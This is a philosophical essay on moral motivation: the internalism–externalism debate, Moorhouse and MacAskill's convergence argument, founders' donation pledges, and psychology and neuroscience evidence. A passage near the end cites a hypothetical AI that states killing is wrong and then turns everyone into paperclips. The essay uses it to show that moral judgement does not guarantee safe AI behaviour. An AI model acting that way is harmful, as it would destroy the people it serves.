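# The gap between agreeing on what is right and being motivated to do it

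## Why agreeing on what is right may not change what people do

People often judge that they ought to do something and then do not do it. Philosophers study this gap as part of moral motivation, which concerns how far a belief about right and wrong motivates the person who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject (2006) starts from the everyday observation that moral judgements typically motivate people at least to some degree, but people do not always behave as they think they ought. The gap matters to writers on the long-term future because advanced AI might one day help people settle moral questions that are still open, but people would still have to act on the answers.

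Charitable giving is a familiar example. An engineer with a good salary reads the arguments for giving a tenth of her income to the very poor. She finds no fault in them and sincerely tells her friends so. A year later she still agrees but has given nothing. Perhaps the conclusion never motivated her at all. Perhaps it did, but she wanted a new kitchen more. Or perhaps she fully intended to give and never filled in the form. An observer who knew only that she gave nothing couldn't tell which explanation was right.

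The same puzzle arises, with much larger sums, for the people whom AI is making rich. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in a January 2026 essay of "personal fortunes well into the trillions". According to Fortune (2026), he also wrote there that he and his six co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. When the company's shares went on sale in November, the pledge was worth about $112 billion at the offer price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and their timing, amounts and recipients remain open. It is too early to tell whether the founders will keep their word, because a lock-up stops them from selling many of their shares for up to a year.

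Signers of the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett founded in 2010, promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or at death. The Institute for Policy Studies (2025) counted 256 signers and found that the wealth of those who are still billionaires had grown by 283% since they signed. Of the 57 original signatories, only one living couple had given away half, according to the institute's figures in Fortune (2026). This does not mean that the other living signers have broken the pledge, since it lets them wait until death, and a fortune that grows this fast is hard to give away. Still, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), thinks that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects more urgency from donors whose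 money comes from AI. These figures do not show why signers have kept the rest of their money.

### From a shared belief to a good outcome

At least five steps separate a moral truth that someone could know from a world made better by it, and each step can fail even when the others succeed.

1. People form the judgement. A kind and determined person who has the wrong view of what matters will do the wrong thing with great energy.
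2. The judgement brings a motive. The engineer may accept that she ought to give and feel no pull towards giving.
3. The motive outweighs its rivals. She may feel the pull, and feel the pull of the kitchen more.
4. The person follows through. She may decide to give, prefer giving to everything else she could do with the money, and put it off until the year is over.
5. The action succeeds. She may give, and the money may achieve nothing.

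The last of these is easy to underrate. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that putting charitable money to use is hard and "not an automatic step". GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, can only pay people who have a mobile phone, so it has spent part of this year building up a supply of phones in case it receives much more money. In a whole society, the obstacle may be political. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) considers how future people might mistreat digital minds. They might have false beliefs about what they owe them, or have true beliefs and not care. Or some people might have the right beliefs and motives but live under a political system that lets a majority, or a powerful minority, overrule them.

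Not caring, caring too little, and caring but failing to act are worth distinguishing in practice because they call for different remedies. If the engineer cares too little, making giving cheaper might lead her to give, and so might making her richer, once she has her kitchen. If she cares enough but never gets round to it, the price isn't what stops her, and a standing order at the bank would do more. None of these measures helps if she does not care. She would need some other reason to give, such as a tax or the good opinion of her neighbours, or what she wants would have to change.

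It is much disputed whether people would come to agree about morality, even with excellent advice from machines. But if we assume that they would, any poor outcome must be due to motive, will or power rather than moral disagreement. It therefore helps to distinguish moral convergence, in which different people come to hold the same moral beliefs, from motivational convergence, in which they also come to share a significant motive to act on them.

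### Moorhouse and MacAskill on convergence

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill distinguish agreeing on what is right from being motivated to do it. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most of those who hold power would come to see correctly which futures are good and also be "significantly motivated" to bring such a future about. They call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", or WAM-convergence.

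The convergence must be widespread because otherwise the people who understand and care may control too little. It must be accurate because everyone could otherwise unite behind a mistake. It must also be motivational, or the world could contain many people like the engineer. The word "significantly" matters too, because a faint wish to do good that is outweighed by every other wish would not change behaviour. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that people might not start with this motive but acquire it through reflection.

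The definition leaves out the fifth step, power to succeed, because the phrase "reasonably good conditions" covers it. Conditions are reasonably good when nothing major, such as an early decision that later generations cannot undo, blocks people who are trying to bring about a very good future. Moorhouse and MacAskill then assume that WAM-convergence would be enough. On that assumption, even a world dictator might produce an excellent future by working out what is valuable, coming to want it and mostly getting it. A surprising number of people who read their drafts believed something like this. The dictator's motivation is essential, because one who understood ethics perfectly but had no wish to act on it would not bring about that future.

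They ask for so much because, they claim, a very good future is a narrow target. Their scale runs from extinction, at zero, to a "best feasible future", meaning a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. *No Easy Eutopia*, in the same series, argues that only a narrow range of futures reaches that mark unless people make serious, coordinated efforts. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with war ended and nature restored. This utopia might still treat its digital minds as property, be tiny compared with what the resources of other galaxies could support, or rest on a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well. Any one of these flaws, on some plausible moral view, could lose most of the achievable value.

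Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future behaves like a product of many factors, so a very low score on one factor can make the total value low even if the others are high. With five factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a society that scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the fifth has an average of 0.74, but the product is only about 0.07.

This is why weak motivation can do so much damage. People who care only a little about doing right will correct the errors that are easy to correct and those that annoy them. They are likely to leave the errors whose victims cannot complain, and it may be possible to design digital workers who never complain. One such uncorrected error can greatly reduce the whole product. Weak motivation can also lose value more directly. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people devote to the best uses, then a society that agrees completely about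 those uses but devotes 3% of its resources to them gets roughly 3% of what it could have had, plus whatever good its other spending does.

Weak moral motivation matters less if the standard is less demanding. On some moral views, value levels off once certain needs are met, and a very rich civilisation could meet those needs with a small fraction of its wealth. Faint benevolence might then be enough. Self-interest would also help a good deal. Few people in history have wanted to make the whole world rich, as Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves observe, yet the world is far richer than it was a few centuries ago. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online exchange with readers, Moorhouse warned against taking "a tiny fraction of the best" to mean "barren". A future that scores close to zero on the scale could still be vastly better than the present, and its joys would be real. One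 reader in that exchange questioned the aim itself, arguing that if people will probably miss the narrow target anyway, they would do better to improve the institutions and habits that move society towards better outcomes, whatever those turn out to be.

How much one should worry about weak motives therefore depends on how seriously one takes the scale, which has a consequence many will resist. By its definition of value, a future is worth less than half as much as the best one if a fifty-fifty gamble between the best future and extinction would be preferable to having that future for certain. So if common-sense utopia is not even mostly great, such a gamble on everyone's survival would be better than having that utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this does not seem intuitively obvious, and add that hoping for a gamble is different from being permitted to take it on other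 people's behalf. Someone who rejects the comparison can still accept nearly everything they say about motives, and conclude that less is at stake.

Their overall estimate is that the future, given survival, has an expected value of 5 to 10% of what it might have. This is a judgement, and it has shifted. MacAskill had earlier put the figure below 1%, raised it to nearly 10% after meeting some of the arguments in the essay, and lowered it slightly after more analysis. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, he calls it "my own best guess" and says that it leaves out the risk of futures containing suffering on an astronomical scale, which he considers a big caveat. Because the figure is an expected value, 10% could mean a one-in-ten chance of the best outcome and nothing otherwise, or the certainty of an outcome a tenth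 as good. Most of the optimism in the estimate doesn't depend on WAM-convergence, which MacAskill and his co-author think unlikely. They put more hope in partial convergence, where a motivated minority gets much of what it wants through trade.

If the figure is anywhere near right, the room for improvement is large. MacAskill assumes an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best, both close to his own views. He calculates that raising the 10% to 12.5% would then do as much good as removing the risk of extinction.

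### Wanting to do right, and wanting things that are right

People can be motivated by what is good in two ways, and only one of these motivations changes when their moral beliefs change. Philosophers call them motivation *de dicto* and *de re*, roughly "of what is said" and "of the thing itself". Moorhouse and MacAskill explain the difference through a character named Alice.

Alice gives money every month to a food bank in her city and believes this is the best use of it. An AI adviser whose reasoning she trusts then persuades her that the money would do far more good if it went towards protecting digital minds. Suppose she had always wanted to feed hungry people in her city. Her motive was then *de re*, meaning that she wanted a particular thing, which she also believed was best. She now believes something else is best but keeps giving to the food bank. She need not be selfish or weak-willed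 to do so, because she never had a desire to do whatever is best, and without one her new belief gives her no motive to move the money. If instead she wanted, at least in part, to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, her motive was *de dicto*, and she moves the money. The *de dicto* motive also gave her a reason to consult the adviser, which the *de re* motive would not have done.

If everyone in a society had the first Alice's psychology, they would all be generous and each would have a cause. They could all come to accept the same surprising moral conclusion without changing how they spend their money. This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill define WAM-convergence in terms of motivation *de dicto*, which is motivation to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. If the target is narrow and possibly strange, what people already love is unlikely to lie on it, and they would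 hit it only by coincidence if no one aimed at it.

The requirement conflicts with a good deal of moral philosophy. Many philosophers think that a person who helps a friend because helping is right, and not for the friend's sake, has a cold or even "fetishistic" attitude. Michael Smith used this complaint to argue against motivational externalism, the view that a moral judgement has no necessary connection to motivation. He said externalists must explain why good people reliably act on their moral judgements by appealing to just such a standing desire to do whatever is right, known as motivation *de dicto*. Bosco (2025) has questioned whether the charge is as decisive as Smith believed. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that motivation *de dicto* has a bad reputation but hold that a mostly-great future may need some people to have it. The complaint seems strongest against someone who has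 no other moral motive. Alice can care about the people at the food bank for their own sake and also want to do whatever is right, which includes being ready to learn that others need her more. The second desire then only has to be strong enough to make her move some of the money.

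## Whether a moral judgement carries a motive with it

Smith's complaint about people who care only about doing right belongs to a long dispute over whether a moral judgement can fail to motivate the person who makes it. When the engineer agreed that she ought to give and then gave nothing, one possible explanation was that the conclusion had never motivated her. Some philosophers deny that this can happen to anyone who sincerely makes the judgement. If they are right, moral convergence would bring some motivational convergence, and a good deal would depend on how much.

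### Internalism and externalism

Motivational internalists think that a moral judgement must come with a motive. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) sets out the simplest version of the view, that anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has at least some motive to do it. A judgement here is a state of mind, so a liar who says "I ought to" is no counterexample. Nearly everyone agrees that moral judgements and motives usually go together. Internalists add that it is impossible to make a moral judgement without having a motive, most often because they think this is part of what "moral judgement" means.

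Externalists say that a person can judge an act to be right without having any motive to do it, even if this is rare. Almost all parents want their children to thrive, but a parent who does not is still conceivable without contradiction, and externalists see the link between moral judgement and motive in the same way.

Writers use the word "strong" for more than one kind of internalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a traditional usage in which strong internalists hold that the moral judgement itself motivates, without a separate desire, while weak internalists hold only that judgement and motive necessarily go together, whatever the motive's source. Other writers call internalism strong when it admits no exceptions. Neither usage concerns how powerful the motive is, so someone could be a strong internalist in both senses and still think that the motive is always feeble.

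Most of the recent work responds to possible exceptions. A severely depressed man may judge that he ought to visit his mother but feel no inclination to go. Many internalists therefore defend conditional internalism, the view that the motive necessarily accompanies the judgement in people who meet some condition. They have proposed that the person must be psychologically normal, practically rational, or perceptive enough to grasp what makes the act right. The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then this version of the view is true by definition, and internalists have told us nothing about moral judgement.

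Some apparent exceptions do not seem to involve illness or irrationality. The Stanford entry describes a woman who spends twenty years helping the sick and poor because she judges that she ought to. She then decides she has done enough and loses the motive, but still makes the judgement. She seems sane and sincere, and seems to mean the same thing by "ought" as before. To account for cases like hers, some philosophers have moved to deferred internalism, which requires only that some connected moral judgement came with a motive, whether her own from years ago or one that other people make. Jon Tresan has explored a communal version, in which a belief counts as moral only if beliefs of that kind motivate people in the believer's community. He compares this to the word "planet". Every planet necessarily orbits a star because we don't call a body a planet if it doesn't, even though nothing in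 the planet itself forces it to orbit one.

Each of these weaker versions of internalism is easier to believe but less useful for predicting what anyone will do. If the simple version is true, the engineer must feel some motivation to give. If a conditional version is true, she must feel it unless something is wrong with her. If the communal version is true, she may feel none, as long as enough people around her do.

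Philosophers divide almost evenly on the question. In PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* (2020), part of a large survey of the profession, 41.0% of 1,429 respondents accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39.3% towards externalism. Another 11.7% were undecided, and 6.3% thought the question too unclear to answer. PhilPapers' comparison with its 2009 survey, which counts answers a little differently, shows internalism falling from 34.9% to 29.6% and externalism rising from 29.8% to 33.2%. Among specialists in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are, externalism leads by 44.8% to 41.2%, according to figures from the same survey cited in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024).

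### Three claims that are hard to hold together

Much of the interest in internalism comes from its part in an argument about the nature of moral judgement. Each of the following claims is plausible, but it is hard to accept all three:

1. Moral judgements are beliefs.
2. Beliefs alone do not motivate.
3. Moral judgements necessarily motivate.

If the second and third are true, a moral judgement always brings a motive with it, and no belief could do that alone. It seems to follow that a moral judgement is not a belief. The argument goes back to David Hume's writing, although scholars disagree about whether he meant to make it.

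Non-cognitivists accept the conclusion and reject the first claim. In their view, to judge that stealing is wrong is to be against it rather than to describe it, and being against something is already a motive. They then have to explain why moral judgements resemble beliefs so closely. People hold them with more or less confidence, give evidence for them and abandon them when the arguments for them fail.

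Philosophers such as John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon reject the second claim and say that a moral belief can motivate by itself, or can produce the desire that does. Externalists such as David Brink and Peter Railton reject the third. They think that there are moral facts and that people have beliefs about them, but that whether those beliefs motivate someone depends on other facts about the person. Russ Shafer-Landau rejects both the second and the third. He holds that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, but that exhaustion, depression or a very strong contrary impulse can prevent this.

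Michael Smith tries to keep all three claims in a refined form. In his account, to judge an act right is, roughly, to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. Someone who believes this but has no wish to do the act is inconsistent, much like someone who accepts an argument's premises but rejects its conclusion. A rational person will therefore come to want to do what she judges right, even though the judgement is only a belief. Tresan's point about planets suggests another way to keep all three claims. If a belief counts as moral only when a motive accompanies it, something other than the belief can supply the motive, and the claims do not conflict.

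### Whether a belief can motivate by itself

The second claim, known as the Humean theory of motivation, is probably still the dominant view. The belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection leads a patient to take it only if she wants to be cured, or wants something else the cure would bring. Humeans think moral beliefs work the same way.

One argument for the theory is that two people can both believe they have a duty to contribute to famine relief, yet one writes a cheque to Oxfam and the other feels no inclination to. Humeans argue that if the belief were enough to motivate, both would feel inclined to give. Their opponents reply that the second person may differ in some further belief, or may have felt inclined to give but had a stronger motive for keeping the money. Either account could be true of the engineer.

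A more ambitious argument rests on what philosophers call direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas desires are for making the world fit them. If someone believes a window is shut and finds it open, the belief is mistaken and they should give it up. If they wanted it shut, the desire is not mistaken, and the sensible response is to shut the window. Humeans conclude that no single mental state could be both a belief and a desire, because it would have to change when the facts contradict it and also persist despite them.

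Margaret Little replies that a state can have both directions of fit if each concerns a different proposition. A virtuous person might believe that her neighbour's suffering ought to be relieved and, in the same state of mind, desire that it be relieved. The belief is meant to fit the moral facts. The desire can persist while the suffering continues, because the continued suffering is no evidence against the belief. This seems enough to rebut the charge of incoherence, but it does not show that anyone is ever in such a state. A Humean can still say that Little has described a belief and a desire that often occur together, but either of which could always occur without the other.

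Appeals to experience have not settled the matter either. Shafer-Landau points out that people who resist a temptation tend to say they believed resisting was right, and do not mention a desire. He also describes a woman who wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school, finds the work dull and leaves to become a carpenter. Her belief seems to have motivated her to enrol, since she had no desire to be a lawyer. Humeans answer that people are poor judges of their own motives, and that she may well have wanted to please her parents or earn the salary. Little suspects that no argument this narrow will decide the question, because each side's view depends on a larger theory of what it is to act for reasons.

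The disagreement affects how far explanation can motivate someone. McDowell and others who drop the second claim trace a failure of motivation to a failure of understanding. On their view, the engineer does not fully understand what her judgement means for the people she could help, and a good enough teacher, human or artificial, might get her to understand it and so want to give. If the Humeans are right, she could understand everything and still have no motive to give, and further explanation would help only if it connected with something she already wanted.

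### Smith's argument from changes of mind

Smith argued for internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and restated his case two years later. He begins with what happens when people change their minds. A friend from graduate school once believed that the right thing to do was always whatever produced the most happiness. Argument gradually persuaded the friend that it is sometimes right to favour his own family and friends even when this does less good overall, and his motives changed along with his judgement. Smith thinks that we expect this of any good and strong-willed person, and that a theory of moral judgement ought to explain it.

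Internalists can easily explain why a person's motives change when his moral judgements do, because they hold that judging an act right brings with it a motive to do it. Externalists need something else in the person to connect judgement and motive. A fondness for happiness or for family can't be that connection, because either might be the thing he changes his mind about. According to Smith, only motivation *de dicto*, the desire to do what is right whatever that turns out to be, is general enough.

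Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, points out that Smith makes two separate objections to this explanation, which later writers often treat as one. One is that it gets the friend's psychology wrong. The natural description is that he used to want people in general to be happy, for its own sake, and now also wants good things for his family, for their own sake. Externalists have to say that he only ever wanted these things as a means to doing right. Smith calls this a "manifestly false and theory-driven redescription".

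Smith's other charge against externalism is fetishism. He says good people care directly about justice, equality and the welfare of those they love, whereas an externalist's good person would look after her children only because it is right.

David Copp replies that a desire to do right leaves room for direct concern for other people, which would apply to Alice too. He also sees nothing fetishistic in such a desire. Externalists do not have to rely on it, he adds, because a good person could simply be disposed to come to want to do an act, directly and not as a means to anything, whenever she comes to believe it is right. This disposition connects judgement and motive as reliably as Smith requires, but it is contingent, since other people might lack it. Copp also doubts that people's motives follow their moral judgements as dependably as the argument assumes.

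Sigrún Svavarsdóttir stays closer to the view that Smith attacks. In her account, a good person has a general desire to be moral, but this is a concern for what is honest, fair, kind and considerate rather than for rightness in the abstract. This desire leads the person from judging that she ought to help someone to wanting to help, and she need not think "this is the right thing to do" along the way. The new desire can then become independent of the general one. A man might start visiting a sick neighbour because he thinks he should, and a year later go because he is fond of her.

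Kauppinen finds these answers inadequate because, although it is easy to show that a desire to do right need not be a fetish, this alone does not explain why motives follow judgements across the board. A more elaborate proposal, which he finds in Copp and James Dreier, is that good people have a second-order desire to acquire a direct desire for whatever is right. He thinks it implausible that everyone whose motives follow their judgements has anything so complicated in mind, and doubts that anyone would describe Smith's friend this way unless they had a theory to defend.

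More important for whether agreement would change behaviour, internalists and externalists are trying to explain only the motives of "moralists". Smith defines a moralist as someone whose motives reliably follow her judgements, at least when she is being rational. Both sides therefore agree that a moralist who changes her mind will change her motives, but they disagree about why. The argument could be sound without showing how many people are moralists.

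### The amoralist

Externalists usually make their case with the amoralist, a person who sincerely judges acts right and wrong but has no motive to act accordingly. If such a person is possible, the simplest form of internalism is false. Shafer-Landau argues that amoralists are not conceptually impossible, because we can conceive of them. Michael Stocker gave a well-known example in 1979 of a political figure who in his youth cared about suffering all over the world and worked to relieve it. He now cares only about his family and close friends. He knows that he could still do a great deal for others, but he no longer wants to.

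Internalists have an old reply, due to R. M. Hare. A convicted man who hopes for a lighter sentence may tell the judge that what he did was wrong, but mean only that other people call it wrong. He is using the word in "inverted commas", to report a judgement he does not share. Smith argues instead that people who use moral words and feel nothing have not mastered the concepts. Critics find both replies ad hoc. Some unmoved people may be insincere or confused, but it is hard to see why all of them must be, unless one already assumes internalism. Nick Zangwill offers mercenaries as his example. According to Sharadin's review of a collection of essays, *Motivational Internalism* (2015), Zangwill compares the claim that mercenaries must really care deep down to a student's claim that everybody is selfish deep down.

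Some internalists reply that stories like Stocker's are believable only because of their background, in which his politician used to care. It is much harder to believe in a whole community that sorts actions into "right" and "wrong" roughly as we do although none of its members has ever felt any pull towards what they call right. We might say that these people were not making moral judgements. Externalists answer that they can imagine amoralists without any such background, but internalists suspect that they are tacitly assuming one. Ragnar Francén has suggested that the two sides may simply have different concepts of moral judgement, and that each applies its own correctly.

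Kauppinen proposes, in a view he calls disjunctivism, that the two sides are thinking of different states of mind. A moral intuition, in his sense, is how something seems to a person, much as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after one has measured them. He thinks that moral intuitions consist of emotions such as anger and guilt, so they motivate by their nature, though other motives can defeat them. Moral beliefs, in his view, are ordinary beliefs, and their link with motivation is contingent. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't do it when the moment comes. Kauppinen explains that handing Jim over doesn't seem right to Huck, and that this intuition motivates him more strongly than his belief.

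In Kauppinen's account, belief and motive still go together much of the time, because one intuition often produces both. People are most likely to have a moral belief without the motive when they take the belief on trust. Kauppinen imagines Frank, who never has moral intuitions and relies on an adviser he regards as a moral authority. When the adviser tells him that his old view was mistaken, Frank changes his belief. But the matter still strikes him as it did before, so he will act on the new belief only if he already wants to do whatever is right. Kauppinen uses Frank to answer Smith, by showing that a general desire to do right is the correct explanation of why some people act on a new moral belief, and not a forced one. Most people would be in roughly Frank's position if they learned moral truths from an AI whose reasoning they trusted but could not follow. If Kauppinen is right, agreement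 reached this way would come with less motivation than agreement reached by looking at the victims.

None of this changes what the amoralist does or how much money the poor receive. Suppose the engineer has no motive to give. An externalist says that she judges she ought to give and is unmoved. An internalist who allows no exceptions says that she does not really judge that she ought to, whatever she tells her friends. If many people are like her, the externalist will say that people's moral judgements converged but their motives did not, and the internalist will say that their judgements converged less than they seemed to.

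### Evidence from psychopathy and brain damage

Some philosophers have looked for real amoralists. People with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by traits such as callousness and a lack of remorse, are the obvious candidates because they often seem to know that what they do is wrong, but it is harder to establish whether they do. One test asks people whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting is not. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that the psychopaths in a small sample of James Blair's did not make this distinction and tended to say that every forbidden act was wrong regardless of permission. That would suit internalists, who could say that such people lack the moral concept. But when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues used a forced-choice version of the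 test, overall psychopathy did not predict a worse score, although its emotional component did.

Later findings are mixed. The result stated in the title of a 2013 study, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, is what an externalist would predict. But *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) found that psychopathy did affect judgements about causing other people distress. It argues that earlier studies missed this because standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reviews such findings, calls the relationships heterogeneous, and suggests as one explanation that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but have too little motivation to act on it.

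*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) also describes an experimental test of Hare's inverted-commas idea, which asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic people merely repeated other people's standards, only their answers about their own views should look abnormal. The results suggested that they differed from other people both in their own standards and in their grasp of society's, which doesn't clearly support either side. Kauppinen adds that a total absence of moral feeling is probably very rare even among psychopaths. If so, most of them have weak moral motives and are not amoralists.

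In 2003, Roskies called patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, a "walking counterexample" to internalism. These patients do well on standard tests of intelligence and reasoning, and they answer questions about moral situations much as other people do, but they often fail to act on such answers in their own lives. They also don't show the slight rise in skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, that certain pictures and events produce in other people. Roskies took this as evidence that their moral judgements came without a motive.

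Roskies's critics have disputed every step of that argument. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued that the patients may be using moral words in Hare's inverted commas, and that they do have some moral motivation. Michael Cholbi questioned whether they have moral beliefs. People who suffered the damage early in life can become violent, while those who suffered it as adults generally do not. Researchers disagree about whether the adults behave better because their moral judgements still motivate them or only because of habit. Roskies has defended her reading but concedes that nobody has yet run the best tests. *Scratching the structure of moral agency*, a 2023 review, also finds it unclear whether the patients undermine internalism.

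Later experiments have strengthened the part of her case about motivation. Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel (2018) tried to arouse patients' empathy in the laboratory and measured what they then did. Their title states their conclusion: *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) drew a similar conclusion in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (2025), 28 patients learned by trial and error which choices won rewards for themselves, for another person or for nobody. Compared with healthy people and people who had damage elsewhere in the brain, they were less accurate when someone else would benefit than when nobody would. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) take up the question of whether such patients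 lack empathy because of low motivation or low ability in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*

These findings are about helping in general, while internalism is a claim about helping that a person judges she ought to do. A patient who makes no effort to win points for a stranger may never have thought he had a duty to. He is evidence against internalism only if we know he sincerely judged that he had this duty, and the two sides disagree about what would count as knowing that. Antti Kauppinen has raised this worry about the whole line of research, saying that philosophers interpret the data through the concept of moral judgement they bring to it.

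Jesse Prinz thinks the evidence favours internalism if it is treated as a claim about human psychology rather than the meaning of words. Brain imaging shows that people are in emotional states when they make moral judgements, and people judge more harshly when experimenters induce disgust in them. If moral judgements consist of emotions, and emotions motivate, then moral judgements motivate. The weak point is the inference from this evidence that moral judgements consist of emotions. Emotions might regularly accompany moral judgements without being part of them, and an externalist would expect this, since people care about the things that morality protects.

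### What people without a theory think

Since philosophers' reactions to the amoralist tend to follow their theories, experimenters have asked non-philosophers. Shaun Nichols found that most of his respondents thought psychopaths could understand moral requirements without having any motive to obey them. Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund presented several versions of a story about Anna, who has no motivation to give to the starving, and asked whether she could still think she was morally required to. In most versions, the majority said she could.

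*In the Thick of Moral Motivation*, by Buckwalter and Turri, suggests that the answer depends on how the question is worded. They distinguish thin belief, which is just taking something to be true, from thick belief, which also involves feeling or commitment. Each participant read about someone who had no motivation to do something. Some then said whether the character "believes" that he or she ought to do it, a question meant to bring out thick belief. The rest said whether the character thinks so "at least on some level", a wording meant to bring out thin belief.

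| Character in the story | "Believes" it | Thinks it "at least on some level" |
|---|---|---|
| Politician who used to help the poor and has lost the motivation | 60% | 78% |
| The same, but he would not help even at almost no cost | 46% | 69% |
| Politician who has never cared about the poor | 0% | 6% |
| Worker who has lost the motivation to be honest about his hours | 17% | 76% |
| The same, but he knows of no moral reason against honesty | 16% | 55% |
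| Copy editor who has stopped correcting comma splices | 65% | 87% |

Buckwalter and Turri conclude that the philosophers' dispute is merely verbal, with internalists right about thick belief and externalists right about thin belief. The pattern is consistent, and it appears for commas as well as for morality, so it may not be specific to morality. But "at least on some level" is also easier to satisfy than "believes". The case of the politician who never cared shows that people do not say yes to it about everybody, but not that they have two kinds of belief in mind rather than one kind with a lower standard. The results for the worker and the politician also differ. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that a man who has spent decades helping the poor may have done his share, whereas no amount of past honesty excuses lying about one's hours today.

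All these surveys test when people are willing to say that somebody has a moral belief, so their results would be the same however many people felt motivated by their own moral beliefs.

### How much of a motive

J. L. Mackie read Plato as holding that anyone who truly knows the Good will pursue it, whatever else he wants. This is why Plato could trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power, and on this view a world dictator who came to understand ethics would also be safe. All contemporary philosophers appear to reject this view. Internalists today claim only that a moral judgement brings some motive, and they allow that other desires can outweigh it and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it.

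"Some motive" can mean a very weak one. Daniel Eggers defends a version of internalism that allows no exceptions, partly by stressing how little it requires. The engineer would meet the requirement if she were willing to press a button that sent money to the poor at no cost to herself. Internalism could therefore be true of everyone alive while the rich gave almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill need people who are "significantly" motivated, and even a successful argument for internalism would show only that people have some motive.

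Externalists can be quite optimistic about moral motivation. If sympathy runs deep in human nature, as Hume thought, most people will have some desire to do what they believe morality requires, though this is not logically necessary. Brink writes that moral motivation can then be "widespread and predictable, even if it is neither necessary, nor universal, nor overriding". Railton points to the common wish to be able to justify one's conduct from an impartial standpoint. He also says that if we want people to take morality seriously, we should ask how to change the way we live so that moral conduct more often serves the ends people already have. An externalist with this view of human nature may expect more good to come of moral agreement than an internalist who thinks the motive guaranteed by a moral judgement is faint.

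So even if the philosophical dispute were settled, we still would not know how much people would do once they agreed on what is right. That depends on how strong the motive is and how often it outweighs competing motives, which are empirical questions.

Some writers have hoped that internalism would make a superintelligent AI safe. If there are objective moral truths and a superintelligence could discover them, it would make correct moral judgements, and if such judgements necessarily motivate, it would have a motive to act well. *Against Coercion* (2026) expresses a similar hope, that an AI which is a genuine moral agent will adopt objective values, if there are any, whether or not its designers want it to. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, notes that this argument requires moral realism, knowable moral truth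 and a form of internalism that compels action, all of them highly contested. A weaker internalism would not be enough, since the machine might not meet the condition under which moral judgements motivate, or might have stronger motives of another kind. Dung argues that even an internalism without exceptions gives no protection, because it limits what we may call a moral judgement and does not predict what a machine will do. Suppose an AI writes excellent papers on ethics, states that killing is wrong, and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist can accept that this is possible, but has to say that the AI was not sincerely judging that killing is wrong, which Dung remarks "is not comforting".

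## Avoiding a moral conclusion, or refusing to be guided by it

Moorhouse and MacAskill do not take sides between internalists and externalists. In their Forethought essay, they use a dilemma to argue that WAM-convergence is unlikely whichever side is right, and whether or not there are moral facts to converge on.

1. Moral realism is either true or false. Realists hold that some things are right or good whatever anyone thinks or wants.
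2. If realism is true, the correct moral view is probably far from what people already want, and most of them would find it weird or even alien.
3. If moral beliefs are also highly motivating by nature, people will choose not to learn the correct view.
4. If moral beliefs are not motivating by nature, people may learn the correct view and carry on as before.
5. If realism is false, people reflect from different starting points and in different ways, and there is little reason to expect them all to reach exactly the same view.

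Charitable giving illustrates both possibilities under realism. Someone may dislike lectures about what she owes the poor because she suspects they would convince her. Or she may listen, agree and give nothing, as the engineer did. Even so, Moorhouse and MacAskill think WAM-convergence is more likely if realism is true, because people are then more likely to end up with the same beliefs. They add that a reader who finds the idea of moral facts confused can instead ask whether aliens and AIs would, under good conditions, reach the same ethical views as humans, or whether only beings who started out much alike would agree.

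### Subjectivism brings morality closer and agreement further away

If realism is false, the alternative they consider most closely is subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on the attitudes of the person judging. In its simplest form, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it, so nobody has to be persuaded to want what is good. But for other people to converge "accurately" from your point of view, they would have to adopt your present preferences, and many of those are about you. You want to avoid starvation much more than you want people in general to avoid it, and the rest of the world won't come to share that preference.

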